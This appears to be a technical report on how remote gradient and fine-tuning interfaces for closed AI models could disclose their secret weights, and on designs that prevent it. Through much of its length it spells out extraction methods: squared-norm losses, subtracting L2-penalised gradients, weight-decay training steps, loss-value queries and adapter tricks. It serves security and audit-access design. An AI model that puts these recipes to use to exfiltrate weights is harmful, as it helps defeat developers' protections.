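# How Researcher-Chosen Loss Functions Can Disclose Model Weights Through Gradients

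## Gradients, loss functions and remote access to secret weights

A gradient interface is a remote service that computes gradients on a machine-learning model the user cannot download. The model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, stay on the developer's servers. The user requests and receives derivatives, which show how fast some measure of the model's behaviour changes when a weight or an input changes slightly. Safety researchers and auditors want gradients because many of their strongest methods need them. Developers hesitate to provide them because the weights are among their most valuable assets and gradients are calculated from those weights.

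The problem gets worse when the user can also write the loss function, the formula whose derivative the service computes. Some formulas have the weights themselves as their derivative. The simplest is half the sum of the squared weights. A service that never releases the weights file can then still disclose the weights by returning them as gradients.

### A model with one weight

Take a model with a single weight, w, which multiplies whatever number comes in. Let w be 3. For an input x of 2 the output is 6. Suppose the right answer, the target t, was 10. A loss function turns the miss into one number that training tries to make small, and a common choice is half the squared error:

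L = ½(wx − t)² = ½(6 − 10)² = 8

The weight gradient is the derivative of this loss with respect to the weight:

∂L/∂w = (wx − t) · x = (−4) · 2 = −8

So near w = 3, the loss falls by about 8 for each unit added to w. For example, raising w to 3.01 raises the output to 6.02 and lowers the loss by 0.08, to 7.92. Training moves every weight a small step against its gradient, and repeats this a great many times. With a step size of 0.1, one step takes w from 3 to 3.8, which raises the output to 7.6 and lowers the loss to 2.88.

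The same loss also has a derivative with respect to what goes in. Hold the weight fixed, vary x, and the input gradient is

∂L/∂x = (wx − t) · w = (−4) · 3 = −12

This figure is useful to someone who can change the model's input but not the model. If 10 represents a harmful output an auditor is trying to provoke, the minus sign means that increasing x brings the model's output closer to it.

Real models have billions of weights, written together as θ. The weight gradient has one number per weight, so a model with seven billion weights has a weight gradient of seven billion numbers. An input gradient is only as long as the input. A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. If each list holds 4,096 numbers, the input gradient for a 100-token prompt has 409,600 entries, less than a ten-thousandth of the length of the weight gradient. Backpropagation,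 the standard procedure for computing gradients, works backwards from the loss through the model's layers and can produce both gradients in the same pass.

A loss function can depend directly on the model's weights and need not involve its outputs. Many ordinary training recipes include a term that penalises large weights.

### Why weights stay secret and why auditors want more than text

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it, copy it and retrain it without asking the developer. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, write that developers keep weights secret to protect intellectual property from competitors and because they fear that dangerous capabilities will spread to people whose misuse is hard to stop afterwards. Safeguards trained into a model offer little protection once others have the weights. Casper, Kolt and colleagues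 (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite several experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

Research access has led to a leak. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the case as its example of accidental exposure.

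Most outside evaluators therefore work with black-box access, meaning they send inputs and read outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. A model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors can test only a tiny fraction of them, and they may miss the most important failures. Casper's group cite jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) as failures that black-box tests have not reliably found.

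Gradients give the search a direction. Attacks on image classifiers typically follow the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the pixels, which Casper and colleagues judge much more effective than unguided search. Text is harder because words do not vary smoothly as pixel values do, but researchers can, for example, use gradients to decide which word substitutions to try. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts found by running a gradient method on a model with public weights. Other attackers estimate a gradient by making many slightly different queries and comparing the answers, which is slow and imprecise. An auditor with access to the model's real gradients would need neither workaround.

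The same paper concedes that attacks devised by people and by some black-box search methods compete well with gradient attacks on language models. But it claims that black-box searches tend to produce attacks in natural language, while gradient searches find strings that look like gibberish and that a person would almost never think to type. Auditors also ask for more than gradients. Some methods need the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and others need to fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

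### Remote analysis without the weights

In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a governance researcher, described an option between publishing a model and withholding it entirely, which he called structured access. In the definition that Bucknall and Trager quote, a developer controls how users interact with an AI system, both to prevent harmful use and to prevent users from escaping the restrictions "by modifying or reproducing the system". A simple example is a chatbot behind an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's software send requests to the developer's software and receive answers.

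Casper's group extend the idea to deeper analysis with what they call "de facto white-box access". White-box access means full access to a system's inner workings, including its weights. With the de facto version, auditors can run any white-box procedure through an API but cannot copy the parameters. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 was an early, partial example, since the training procedure operated on weights that customers never saw. Another proposal would give auditors a mock model for developing their tests, which the developer would then run on the real model.

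In the paper's table of audit techniques, de facto access supports every test of the model that full access supports, from gradient-based attacks to fine-tuning, and the two columns differ only in the row for copying parameters. No service can literally provide this, attractive as it is, because "any procedure" includes one that prints the weights. A filter that blocks the obvious version must also catch formulas that have the same effect.

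Casper and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent reconstruction. Sharing a small subset of weights probably does little harm, whereas sharing the products of weights and the activations they multiply may allow a user to work the weights out. In the one-weight model, a user who knows that the product is 6 and the input is 2 can divide to find that the weight is 3. Casper and colleagues propose a process in which a developer could object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate, and they call the design of such APIs an open area of research.

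### Gradients in the access taxonomies

Bucknall and Trager had already divided access more finely, under five headings (sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying, and "meta", which covers training data and other background information) with several permissions under each. Fine-tuning with a custom loss is item B.2, inspecting the parameters is C.1, and inspecting gradients is C.3. They define C.3 as seeing the gradient of a given loss with respect to the weights, for a given input, without applying the update.

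These permissions are not independent, though listing them separately helps in working out what each project needs. A researcher with only B.2 can submit a loss and query the retrained model through the API. A researcher with only C.3, and a loss that the developer has fixed as ordinary prediction error, sees gradients that reflect the weights only indirectly. A researcher with both can submit a loss built from the weights and read its gradient, which amounts to having C.1. A developer who approved B.2 and C.3 separately could therefore grant C.1, the most sensitive of the three, without considering it.

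In August 2023 the question was hypothetical, since the commercial APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered none of the three. Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" that would give trusted researchers with a demonstrable need more flexible fine-tuning. They did not push for gradient access, and they left out inspection of model internals because they considered it too sensitive while the methods that rely on it were still immature.

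*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a newer taxonomy with three access levels. It aims to clarify the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. AL1 is black-box access. AL2, or grey-box access, adds permissions such as seeing output probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. AL3, or white-box access, adds full access to activations and gradients, as well as fine-tuning on a custom loss. Gradient access and custom losses, which AL3 grants together, are risky in combination.

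They consider AL2, which does not include gradients, "clearly within reach" for developers now. They describe AL3, which does, as experimental. They say it might suit a model whose capabilities have jumped, where the decision to release depends on the evaluation, or a time when privacy-preserving tools can reliably support it. They warn that activations and gradients could help an evaluator recover internal parameters or even the weights, but say that APIs reduce the risk because the parameters stay on the developer's servers. This protects against theft of the weight file but not against a gradient that equals the parameters, since the API is designed to return gradients.

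Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert adopted the same three levels in May 2026. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. Its central matrix rates kinds of access against kinds of security risk. It rates read access to model internals "high" for model theft, meaning that theft would be significantly harder without it, and ordinary querying "medium". The definition of AL3 mentions gradients, but the matrix does not, and the report sets no rule specific to them.

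Its general controls still affect a gradient interface. Hurel and colleagues recommend protecting against model theft with secure enclaves (hardware that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator), session logging, and "no-export environments", which results cannot freely leave. They also want developers to make it technically difficult to extract more information than an evaluation needs. Returning a full weight gradient, which contains one number for each of the model's weights, would probably conflict with both the export restriction and this limit on extraction.

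| Permission | Bucknall and Trager | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one's own loss | Separate item (B.2) | AL3 | Not named |
| Seeing gradients | Separate item (C.3) | AL3 | AL3 |
| Reading the weights | Separate item (C.1) | Not listed at any level | AL3 |

The last row affects how serious a leak through gradients would be. An evaluator at RUSI's AL3 can already read the weights, so the leak would disclose nothing new to them. The January taxonomy does not list reading the weights among its permissions, so the same leak would breach the arrangement. Neither 2026 document distinguishes weight gradients from input gradients, although the two differ enormously in size and the attacks that auditors run on prompts and images mostly need input gradients.

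### Outside access at the end of 2026

No developer of closed frontier models is known to offer outsiders a gradient interface. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to closed models. Access has widened since then, but by means other than gradient interfaces.

Apollo Research, which tests models for covert pursuit of unintended goals, reports in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that frontier companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. The argument for embedding evaluators is largely about timing and company practice. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) holds that testing the finished model is too late, because some of the gravest risks arise while the developer is using the model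 internally. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, again with Charnock as lead author, adds that embedding can combine deeper access with stronger security controls.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Under one agreement, six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

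If the rules allowed it, an embedded evaluator might compute gradients on the company's machines under its supervision. That would serve a small number of vetted people for a few months. A university group that wants to test a new attack on a closed model would still need a service it could call remotely.

### Three choices

Whoever builds such a service must decide who writes the loss, which gradient the service computes, and what it returns. The developer can fix the loss, offer a menu of losses, or accept the researcher's own formula, perhaps on condition that it depends on the weights only through the model's outputs. The service can differentiate the loss with respect to the weights or the inputs. It can return the whole gradient or only a summary, such as the gradient's length or an average with noise added.

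How much a service discloses depends on the combination of these choices. If the researcher writes the loss and the service returns the full weight gradient, one request for the gradient of half the sum of the squared weights yields the entire model. If the service returns input gradients instead, the same loss yields only zeros, because it does not depend on the input. If the service returns only the gradient's length, the researcher gets a single number for the whole model. A rule that losses must depend on the weights only through the model's outputs excludes the request. Each of these changes defeats this particular loss, but a researcher who can write the loss can try others.

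## How a chosen loss makes the gradient equal the weights

### The gradient of half the squared norm

Write a model's n weights as a list, θ = (θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ). The squared norm, ‖θ‖², is the sum of their squares, and the squared-norm loss is half of that:

L(θ) = ½‖θ‖² = ½(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²)

To differentiate with respect to θ₁, hold the other weights fixed. Every term after the first is then a constant, with derivative zero, and the derivative of ½θ₁² is θ₁. The same argument works for each of the other weights. The weight gradient, written ∇L, is therefore

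∇L(θ) = (θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ) = θ

A model with three weights, θ = (0.3, −1.2, 2.0), has a squared-norm loss of ½(0.09 + 1.44 + 4) = 2.765. The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is (0.3, −1.2, 2.0), which is equal to θ. The calculation uses no prompt or training example and does not require running the model. The factor of ½ is only for convenience, since without it the service returns 2θ and the user divides by two.

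This is elementary calculus, but published work on model access does not appear to state it. Charnock and colleagues probably come closest when they warn about parameter recovery, but they do not discuss what one person could do by combining gradients with a custom loss. One paper they cite in support, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), gives an algorithm for learning a two-layer network from its input gradients, which is a different problem. Bucknall and Trager make a similar point about activations, writing that anyone with comprehensive access to them can approximately infer the weights "without significant difficulty". Nobody is known to have stolen a model with a squared-norm loss.

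Some services for open models are flexible enough to run such a loss. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, a tool for writing experiments in ordinary machine-learning code, and NDIF, a shared computing service that runs them on large hosted models. An experiment can compute gradients, change weights or run a training loop, and the user marks which results to send back. Users work on a copy of the parameters, so one person's experiment cannot damage the model for everyone else. Copying does not keep the weights secret, because the squared-norm loss has the same gradient on the copy as on the original.

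That does no harm as long as researchers can already download the hosted models' weights. But Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also encourage commercial providers to adopt the design, and think it is technically feasible for them to do so while keeping their parameters secret. To keep them secret, a company would have to remove some of the freedom that makes the tool attractive.

### Adding the penalty to an ordinary loss

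A service could refuse any loss built from the weights alone. That would not be enough, because developers routinely add the squared norm to an ordinary loss as the penalty on large weights, a practice called L2 regularisation:

total loss = L_data(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here L_data measures the model's errors on some data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If g is the gradient of L_data, the gradient of the total loss is g + λθ. This is a standard result, and *Weight Decay and L2*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, derives it in one line.

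The user sees only the sum, but can separate its parts by requesting the gradient twice with different penalties. Suppose the three-weight model has a data gradient of g = (0.1, 0.05, −0.2). The user requests the gradient first without a penalty, then on the same data with λ = 0.01.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with λ = 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | −0.200 |
| Gradient with λ = 0.01 | 0.103 | 0.038 | −0.180 |
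| Difference | 0.003 | −0.012 | 0.020 |
| Difference divided by 0.01 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 2.0 |

If any two penalties λ₁ and λ₂ return gradients G₁ and G₂, then θ = (G₂ − G₁)/(λ₂ − λ₁). This is exact only if g is the same in both calls. The data, the weights and any random elements of the calculation must therefore stay the same, including dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

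A large penalty removes the need for a second call. With λ set to one million, the service returns (300,000.1, −1,199,999.95, 1,999,999.8). Dividing by a million gives 0.3000001 for the first weight, and the other two results are similarly close to the true weights.

Fixing λ doesn't help the developer much either. Suppose every loss must include a penalty with λ = 0.01, but the user can still scale the data term. Doubling that term changes the returned gradient from (0.103, 0.038, −0.18) to (0.203, 0.088, −0.38). Subtracting the second gradient from twice the first gives (0.003, −0.012, 0.02), which is λθ again. If the service adds up the losses of individual examples, the user can also double the data term by submitting every example twice.

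Rounding limits the accuracy of the subtraction. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If the service rounds both gradients in the table to bfloat16, the user recovers (0.293, −1.196, 2.051). The errors come from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, and a larger λ shrinks these errors. The plain squared-norm loss involves no subtraction, so it can return 16-bit weights exactly as the developer stored them.

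Training software also often clips gradients, scaling down any gradient whose overall length exceeds a limit. Clipping to length 1 turns (0.3, −1.2, 2.0) into about (0.128, −0.510, 0.850). This preserves the proportions, so the user needs only the original length to recover the weights. The user can calculate it from the loss, which is half the squared length. A loss of 2.765 gives a length of √5.53, or about 2.35.

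### Which losses disclose the whole model

A loss defines a map from the weights θ to gradients. If no two sets of weights produce the same gradient, the map can be inverted to recover the weights from the gradient. The user knows which map to invert because they wrote the loss. The squared-norm loss needs no inversion because its gradient is θ itself.

Many other formulas meet the condition. A quarter of the sum of fourth powers has the cubes of the weights as its gradient, which for the example is (0.027, −1.728, 8), and cube roots recover the originals. If the loss is the sum of e raised to each weight, the user takes logarithms. More generally, any smooth, strictly convex loss will do. With one weight, strict convexity means that the slope of the curve always increases from left to right, so each slope occurs at only one point. With many weights the corresponding fact is that, for any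 two different sets a and b,

(∇L(a) − ∇L(b)) · (a − b) > 0

If the two gradients were equal, the left side would be zero. A filter that searches submitted code for a sum of squares therefore catches only one of an unlimited number of losses that disclose the weights.

Rejecting every invertible loss would not stop a user from recovering the weights either. A third of the sum of cubes gives the gradient (0.09, 1.44, 4), the squares of the weights, from which the user cannot tell 0.3 from −0.3. The sum of absolute values gives (1, −1, 1), the signs of the weights. Neither loss is invertible, but the two gradients together determine every weight. A user could also read the model one layer at a time, writing a separate loss for each layer. A check that considers each request separately cannot establish whether the whole series of answers determines the weights.

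Services that accept custom losses can differ in whether they give the loss function access to the model's weights, and this method depends on that access. Descriptions of custom losses can sound broad. For example, Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, part of the documentation for its fine-tuning service Tinker, describes a preset list of common losses and a separate call for "arbitrary differentiable loss functions". But if a custom function receives only the model's outputs, no formula will let it compute the squared norm of the weights, as it could if it received the weights themselves.

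### Loss values and the scale of a leak

Some losses have a harmless gradient and a revealing value. Let the user choose a list of numbers c, one per weight, and define the loss as

L(θ) = c · θ = c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + … + cₙθₙ

The gradient is c, which the user already had, but the value is a linear combination of the weights. With c = (1, 0, 0) it is 0.3, the first weight, and with c = (1, 1, 1) it is 1.1, the sum of all three. Three values from linearly independent choices of c are enough to solve for all three weights.

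The gradient is harmless only if c consists of the user's own numbers. Machine-learning software commonly lets a programmer mark a quantity as constant during differentiation. If c is a copy of θ marked this way, the software returns a gradient equal to the model's weights.

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a consistent figure for a larger model, about one terabyte of memory for 530 billion parameters at the same precision. One call that returns the squared-norm gradient of the 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits therefore returns a 140 GB copy of the model, which takes about 19 minutes to download at one gigabit per second.

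Each call returns only one loss value, so measuring one weight at a time would take 70 billion calls. A user could pack several weights into one value by choosing c carefully, but a 64-bit number can hold at most four 16-bit weights, so this would still take at least 17.5 billion calls. At a thousand calls a second, that is more than six months. An ordinary limit on the number of requests would prevent this, but it would not stop a user from getting all the weights from a single gradient.

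A limit on total data would work against both. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB. It adds that weights are generally harder to compress than text, so a thief could not expect to compress a model enough to fit within a small limit. At 16 bits per weight, 10 GB holds 5 billion weights, a fourteenth of the 70-billion-weight model. But the full gradient of an ordinary loss is 140 GB, the same size as the weights, so the limit would also block researchers who need that gradient for legitimate work, unless they could use sums, scores or noisy gradients instead.

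### Disclosure through a training step

A service that keeps its gradients private can still disclose its model if it returns the change in weights from training (new weights minus old), because weight decay can make that change a scaled copy of the model's weights. A service might return the change so that customers can study what fine-tuning did, and because doing so looks safer than returning the new weights, which would disclose the model directly.

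Write η for the step size, also called the learning rate. If the loss includes the squared-norm penalty, a plain gradient step is

θ_new = θ − η(g + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg

The penalty is called weight decay because, as the right-hand side shows, each step first multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proves that for plain gradient steps, adding the penalty is equivalent to shrinking the weights this way, once the penalty's strength is adjusted for the learning rate.

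If the data gradient g is zero, the change is −ηλθ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the three-weight model changes by (−0.0003, 0.0012, −0.002), and dividing by −0.001 recovers the weights. A user can make g zero by submitting a batch in which no example contributes to the loss. If the service rejects such batches, the user can take two single steps from the same starting point with different penalties and subtract one change from the other, as before. A user who does not know η or λ still learns every weight up to one common scale factor. If the service permits settings where ηλ = 1, the step sets every weight to zero, so the reported change is exactly −θ.

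Researchers usually train large models with more elaborate optimisers. Adam, the best known, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that the equivalence fails under Adam. When the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they should. Their alternative, AdamW, applies the decay directly to the weights, outside the division. On image-classification tasks, it reduced test error by 15 per cent relative to Adam with the penalty.

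The same change makes AdamW disclose more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the decay term as −ηλθ and gives λ = 0.1 as typical for language models. When training starts afresh with a zero data gradient, Adam's part of the step is zero, so the whole step is −ηλθ. Loshchilov and Hutter write the term without the learning rate, which changes only the scale factor.

With the penalty inside the loss, Adam behaves differently. Its first step, for a total gradient G, is

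−η · G/(|G| + ε)

with the division done separately for each weight. The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes in analysing a fine-tuning run, this is approximately −η times the sign of the gradient. When the data gradient is zero, G = λθ, and the three-weight model changes by about (−η, +η, −η). The user learns that the weights are positive, negative and positive, and almost nothing about their sizes. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) treats this reduction to signs as one of the method's two basic ingredients, the other being an adjustment for how noisy each weight's gradients are.

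The signs of 70 billion weights take up 8.75 GB, which is a substantial leak but a poor copy of the model. Whether the weights' sizes stay hidden also depends on the settings. Loshchilov and Hutter's version of the algorithm uses ε = 10⁻⁸. If a user can set λ to 10⁻¹⁰, then λθ is much smaller than ε, so the algorithm divides by nearly the same number for every weight and the changes are nearly proportional to the weights. In the example, they are about −0.0030η, +0.0119η and −0.0196η, which the user can convert back exactly. The user can also recover the sizes by repeating the step. The squared-norm loss is smallest when every weight is zero, so a long enough run drives the model towards zero and the total change towards −θ.

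Rounding protects the weights better here than it does for gradients, at least at normal settings. A learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1 shrink each weight by one part in 100,000. Neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by at least one part in 256, so a weight stored in bfloat16 rounds back to its old value and the reported change is zero. If the service stores its weights at 32 bits, the change is preserved, and the user can recover each weight to within about 0.6 per cent. A higher learning rate improves the accuracy, so a developer relying on rounding would also have to control the learning rate.

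### Low-rank adapters

A common way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources is to freeze it and train a small addition. For a frozen weight matrix W, the addition is the product BA of two thin matrices, called a low-rank adapter, and the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W contains 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000.

Weight decay in this arrangement shrinks B and A but not W, because the optimiser never updates the frozen weights. The weight-decay leak therefore disappears, since a customer who downloads the change learns about the adapter, which the service was going to provide anyway.

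A custom loss can leak the frozen matrix again if its formula can refer to that matrix. If the loss is half the sum of the squared entries of W + BA, its gradient with respect to B is (W + BA)Aᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Adapters usually start with B set to zero, so the gradient is WAᵀ. If the user can choose A so that it picks out the first 16 columns of W, the gradient is those 16 columns. The user can get the next 16 with another request and the whole matrix with 256 requests, even though the service never computes a gradient with respect to W.

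## Allowing only losses computed from the model's outputs

The squared-norm loss works because the user's formula can refer to the model's weights. A service can prevent this by offering a fixed list of losses, so that users choose one and supply data but never write a formula. Or it can accept any formula whose only inputs are the model's outputs, which this report calls an output-only loss.

Thinking Machines offers both in Tinker, its fine-tuning service, and documents them in unusual detail. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* explains that the service trains open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody has a reason to extract weights that are already public, so Tinker illustrates a design but does not test whether that design keeps weights secret.

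### Fixed lists

With a named loss, the server runs the developer's own code. The standard choice for training on example text is cross-entropy. The user supplies the text and one coefficient, c, for each token, and the server computes

L = −(c₁ℓ₁ + c₂ℓ₂ + … + cₘℓₘ)

Here ℓ₁ is the log-probability of the first token, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A log-probability is zero when the model is certain of the token and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. The coefficients are usually 1 for text the model should learn to produce and 0 for the prompt. (Tinker's documentation calls them "weights", but they have nothing to do with the model's weights.)

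An older edition of Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss functions in Tinker* lists three losses: cross-entropy and two for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and training makes the better-scoring text more likely. By November 2026, Thinking Machines listed seven, one of them still an early test version. Users can also adjust some settings that the service used to fix. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 202*, two of the reinforcement-learning losses now accept custom values for the thresholds that prevent overly large updates.

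The documentation describes all seven in terms of the probabilities that models assign to text. One of them, dro, includes a quadratic penalty, but it penalises changes in the model's behaviour rather than large weights. Baseten, which runs a similar service, defines its own version of dro as squaring the difference between the new and old log-probabilities of the text.

A fixed list of losses can still include weight penalties. If a listed loss combined cross-entropy with a squared-norm penalty on the weights and let users set the penalty's strength, users could perform the subtraction described earlier without writing a formula.

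A fixed list of losses makes requests easy to check. For four of the reinforcement-learning losses, Tinker's server accepts exactly three fields of data per example and rejects any request with an extra one. But researchers with an idea for a new loss must wait for the developer to add it. Thinking Machines invites users to propose losses for the list, but a researcher studying a closed model may not want to tell its developer about a new method before trying it.

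### Why an output-only loss cannot contain a weight penalty

Write the model's outputs on the user's data as f₁(θ), f₂(θ), …, fₘ(θ), and let h be the user's formula for combining them. The loss is L(θ) = h(f₁, …, fₘ), and by the chain rule its weight gradient is

∇L(θ) = (∂h/∂f₁)∇f₁(θ) + (∂h/∂f₂)∇f₂(θ) + … + (∂h/∂fₘ)∇fₘ(θ)

Each ∂h/∂f is a single number, which the user influences by choosing h. Each ∇f is the gradient of one output with respect to the weights, which depends on the model and the data. Whatever h the user chooses, the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of these output gradients.

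A weight penalty would add a separate term, λθ, to the gradient, and this term does not pass through any output. For example, if h is a constant such as 5, every ∂h/∂f is zero, so the output-only gradient is zero, whereas a loss with a weight penalty would still have the gradient λθ. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions*, the documentation for another training service, lists as a common pitfall writing a loss that does not depend on the log-probabilities, which produces gradients of zero.

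Consider a model with two weights, a = 2 and b = 3, that multiplies its input by both:

y = abx

For x = 1 the output is 6, and its gradient with respect to (a, b) is (bx, ax) = (3, 2). For any input, the gradient of every output-only loss on this model is a multiple of (3, 2). The squared-norm loss has the gradient (2, 3), which is not a multiple of (3, 2), so no output-only loss can reproduce it.

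Changing the weights to a = 1 and b = 6 leaves the model's output the same for every input, so any loss computed only from outputs also stays the same. The squared-norm loss rises from 6.5 to 18.5, so it cannot be computed from the outputs alone. The same applies to large networks wherever two weight matrices are multiplied together, because doubling one and halving the other leaves the outputs unchanged but generally changes the squared norm.

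The argument fails for a model so simple that its outputs are its weights. The one-weight model with w = 3 returns 3 for an input of 1. If the loss is half the squared output, it equals half the squared weight, and its gradient is 3. But the user already knows the weight from the output, so they learn nothing new from the gradient.

The two-weight example also shows a limit of the output-only rule. The gradient (3, 2) contains both weights in reverse order, so returning weight gradients can disclose a lot even when the loss is ordinary.

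### How Tinker computes a custom loss

In Tinker, a user who needs a loss that isn't on the list writes a function that takes the training data and the model's log-probabilities and returns a number. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* uses the sum of squared log-probabilities as an example, which penalises the model for giving the target tokens low probability. Suppose the model gives two target tokens probabilities of about 0.37 and 0.14, so that their log-probabilities are −1 and −2. The user's machine and the server then share the calculation.

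| Step | Where it happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the text | User's machine | Two target tokens |
| Run the model forward | Server | Log-probabilities (−1, −2) |
| Compute the loss | User's machine | (−1)² + (−2)² = 5 |
| Differentiate it with respect to the log-probabilities | User's machine | (−2, −4) |
| Backpropagate a weighted sum | Server | Weight gradient of −2ℓ₁ − 4ℓ₂ |

The derivative of ℓ² is 2ℓ, which gives the coefficients −2 and −4. The user's machine sends these to the server, which treats them as constants and differentiates the sum

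S = −2ℓ₁ − 4ℓ₂

with respect to the weights. Thinking Machines calls S a surrogate loss. It is linear in the log-probabilities, and its value here is 10 instead of 5, but it has the same weight gradient as the original loss.

To check this for one weight, suppose that increasing it raises ℓ₁ at a rate of 0.5 and lowers ℓ₂ at a rate of 0.1. The derivative of the original loss is 2(−1)(0.5) + 2(−2)(−0.1) = −0.6, and the derivative of the surrogate is −2(0.5) − 4(−0.1) = −0.6. The two derivatives are equal for every other weight too, because the user's formula affects the gradient only through the two coefficients, −2 and −4.

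The match is exact only at the current weights. If a training step moves the log-probabilities to (−0.9, −1.8), the right coefficients become (−1.8, −3.6), and the user's machine has to calculate them again. Each training step with a custom loss therefore needs an extra forward pass. Thinking Machines says a custom loss takes 1.5 times the computation of a named loss, and up to three times as long because of how the service schedules its work. The 1.5 figure makes sense if forward and backward passes take about the same computation, since a named loss needs one forward and one backward pass and a custom loss needs three passes.

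The server receives only the coefficients, not the user's function, so it has no submitted code to inspect, unlike a service that runs users' formulas on its own machines. The function can contain anything, including a sum of squares, but it has no access to the model's weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* gives the method a setting for the type of input a custom loss receives, and the setting accepts only "logprobs", so researchers cannot use this method to write a loss based on the model's activations.

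This arrangement also prevents the leak through loss values described earlier. In Tinker, the user's own machine computes the value of a custom loss from log-probabilities it already has, so the user learns nothing new from that value.

### What users can express

Custom losses can combine several pieces of text. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains a model to favour one of two responses, and its loss depends on the difference between their log-probabilities. Another example in the documentation trains the model on a multiple-choice question and counts only the four answer letters out of the whole vocabulary.

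Suppose the model gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and B is correct. The remaining 0.2 goes to other tokens. The four probabilities become 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125 when scaled to add up to 1. The loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and its derivatives with respect to the four log-probabilities are (0.25, −0.5, 0.125, 0.125). Training on these derivatives makes B more likely and the other three letters less likely.

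The server can perform this calculation with the named cross-entropy loss. Because cross-entropy begins with a minus sign, the user's machine reverses the gradient's signs and sends (−0.25, 0.5, −0.125, −0.125) as the token coefficients. Tinkex, a third-party version of Tinker's client software, also describes setting the coefficients to minus the gradient.

A fixed list can therefore be much less restrictive than it looks. If it includes cross-entropy with arbitrary coefficients, and the service returns log-probabilities, users can reproduce the effect of any smooth output-only loss on those log-probabilities without the developer's approval. A developer who wants to limit users to a few training methods must also limit the coefficients. Allowing only 0 and 1 would rule out both examples above, because the multiple-choice loss needs negative and fractional coefficients, and the squared log-probabilities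 need 2 and 4. Limiting the coefficients is not necessary for keeping out weight penalties, however, because the gradient is a weighted sum of output gradients whatever the coefficients are.

To keep a model from drifting during training, researchers can apply a penalty to its outputs. One of Fireworks' examples stores a reference model's log-probabilities on the user's machine and adds to the loss 0.001 times the amount by which the trained model's log-probabilities exceed them. Researchers can also request weight decay as an optimiser setting, which Tinker sets to zero by default.

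### Applying gradients without returning them

Restricting the loss limits which gradients a service can compute. Whether the user sees them is a separate decision. Tinker, for example, accumulates gradients on the server, and a second call runs the optimiser to update the model with them.

The documentation is inconsistent about what the first call returns. According to the *TrainingClient* page, the result contains "gradients", but Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput* lists no weight gradients among the result's fields. The fields it lists are the type of the output records, a set of results for each example (such as log-probabilities), and training metrics. The only gradient a custom loss requires anyone to transmit is the short list of coefficients, one per target token, which the user sends to the server.

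A service could adopt either safeguard without the other.

| | Service returns the weight gradient | Service applies the gradient and does not return it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss may refer to the weights | One call can return the whole model | Loss values can still disclose weights, a little at a time |
| Output-only loss | User gets a weighted sum of output gradients | User sees outputs, and how training changes them |

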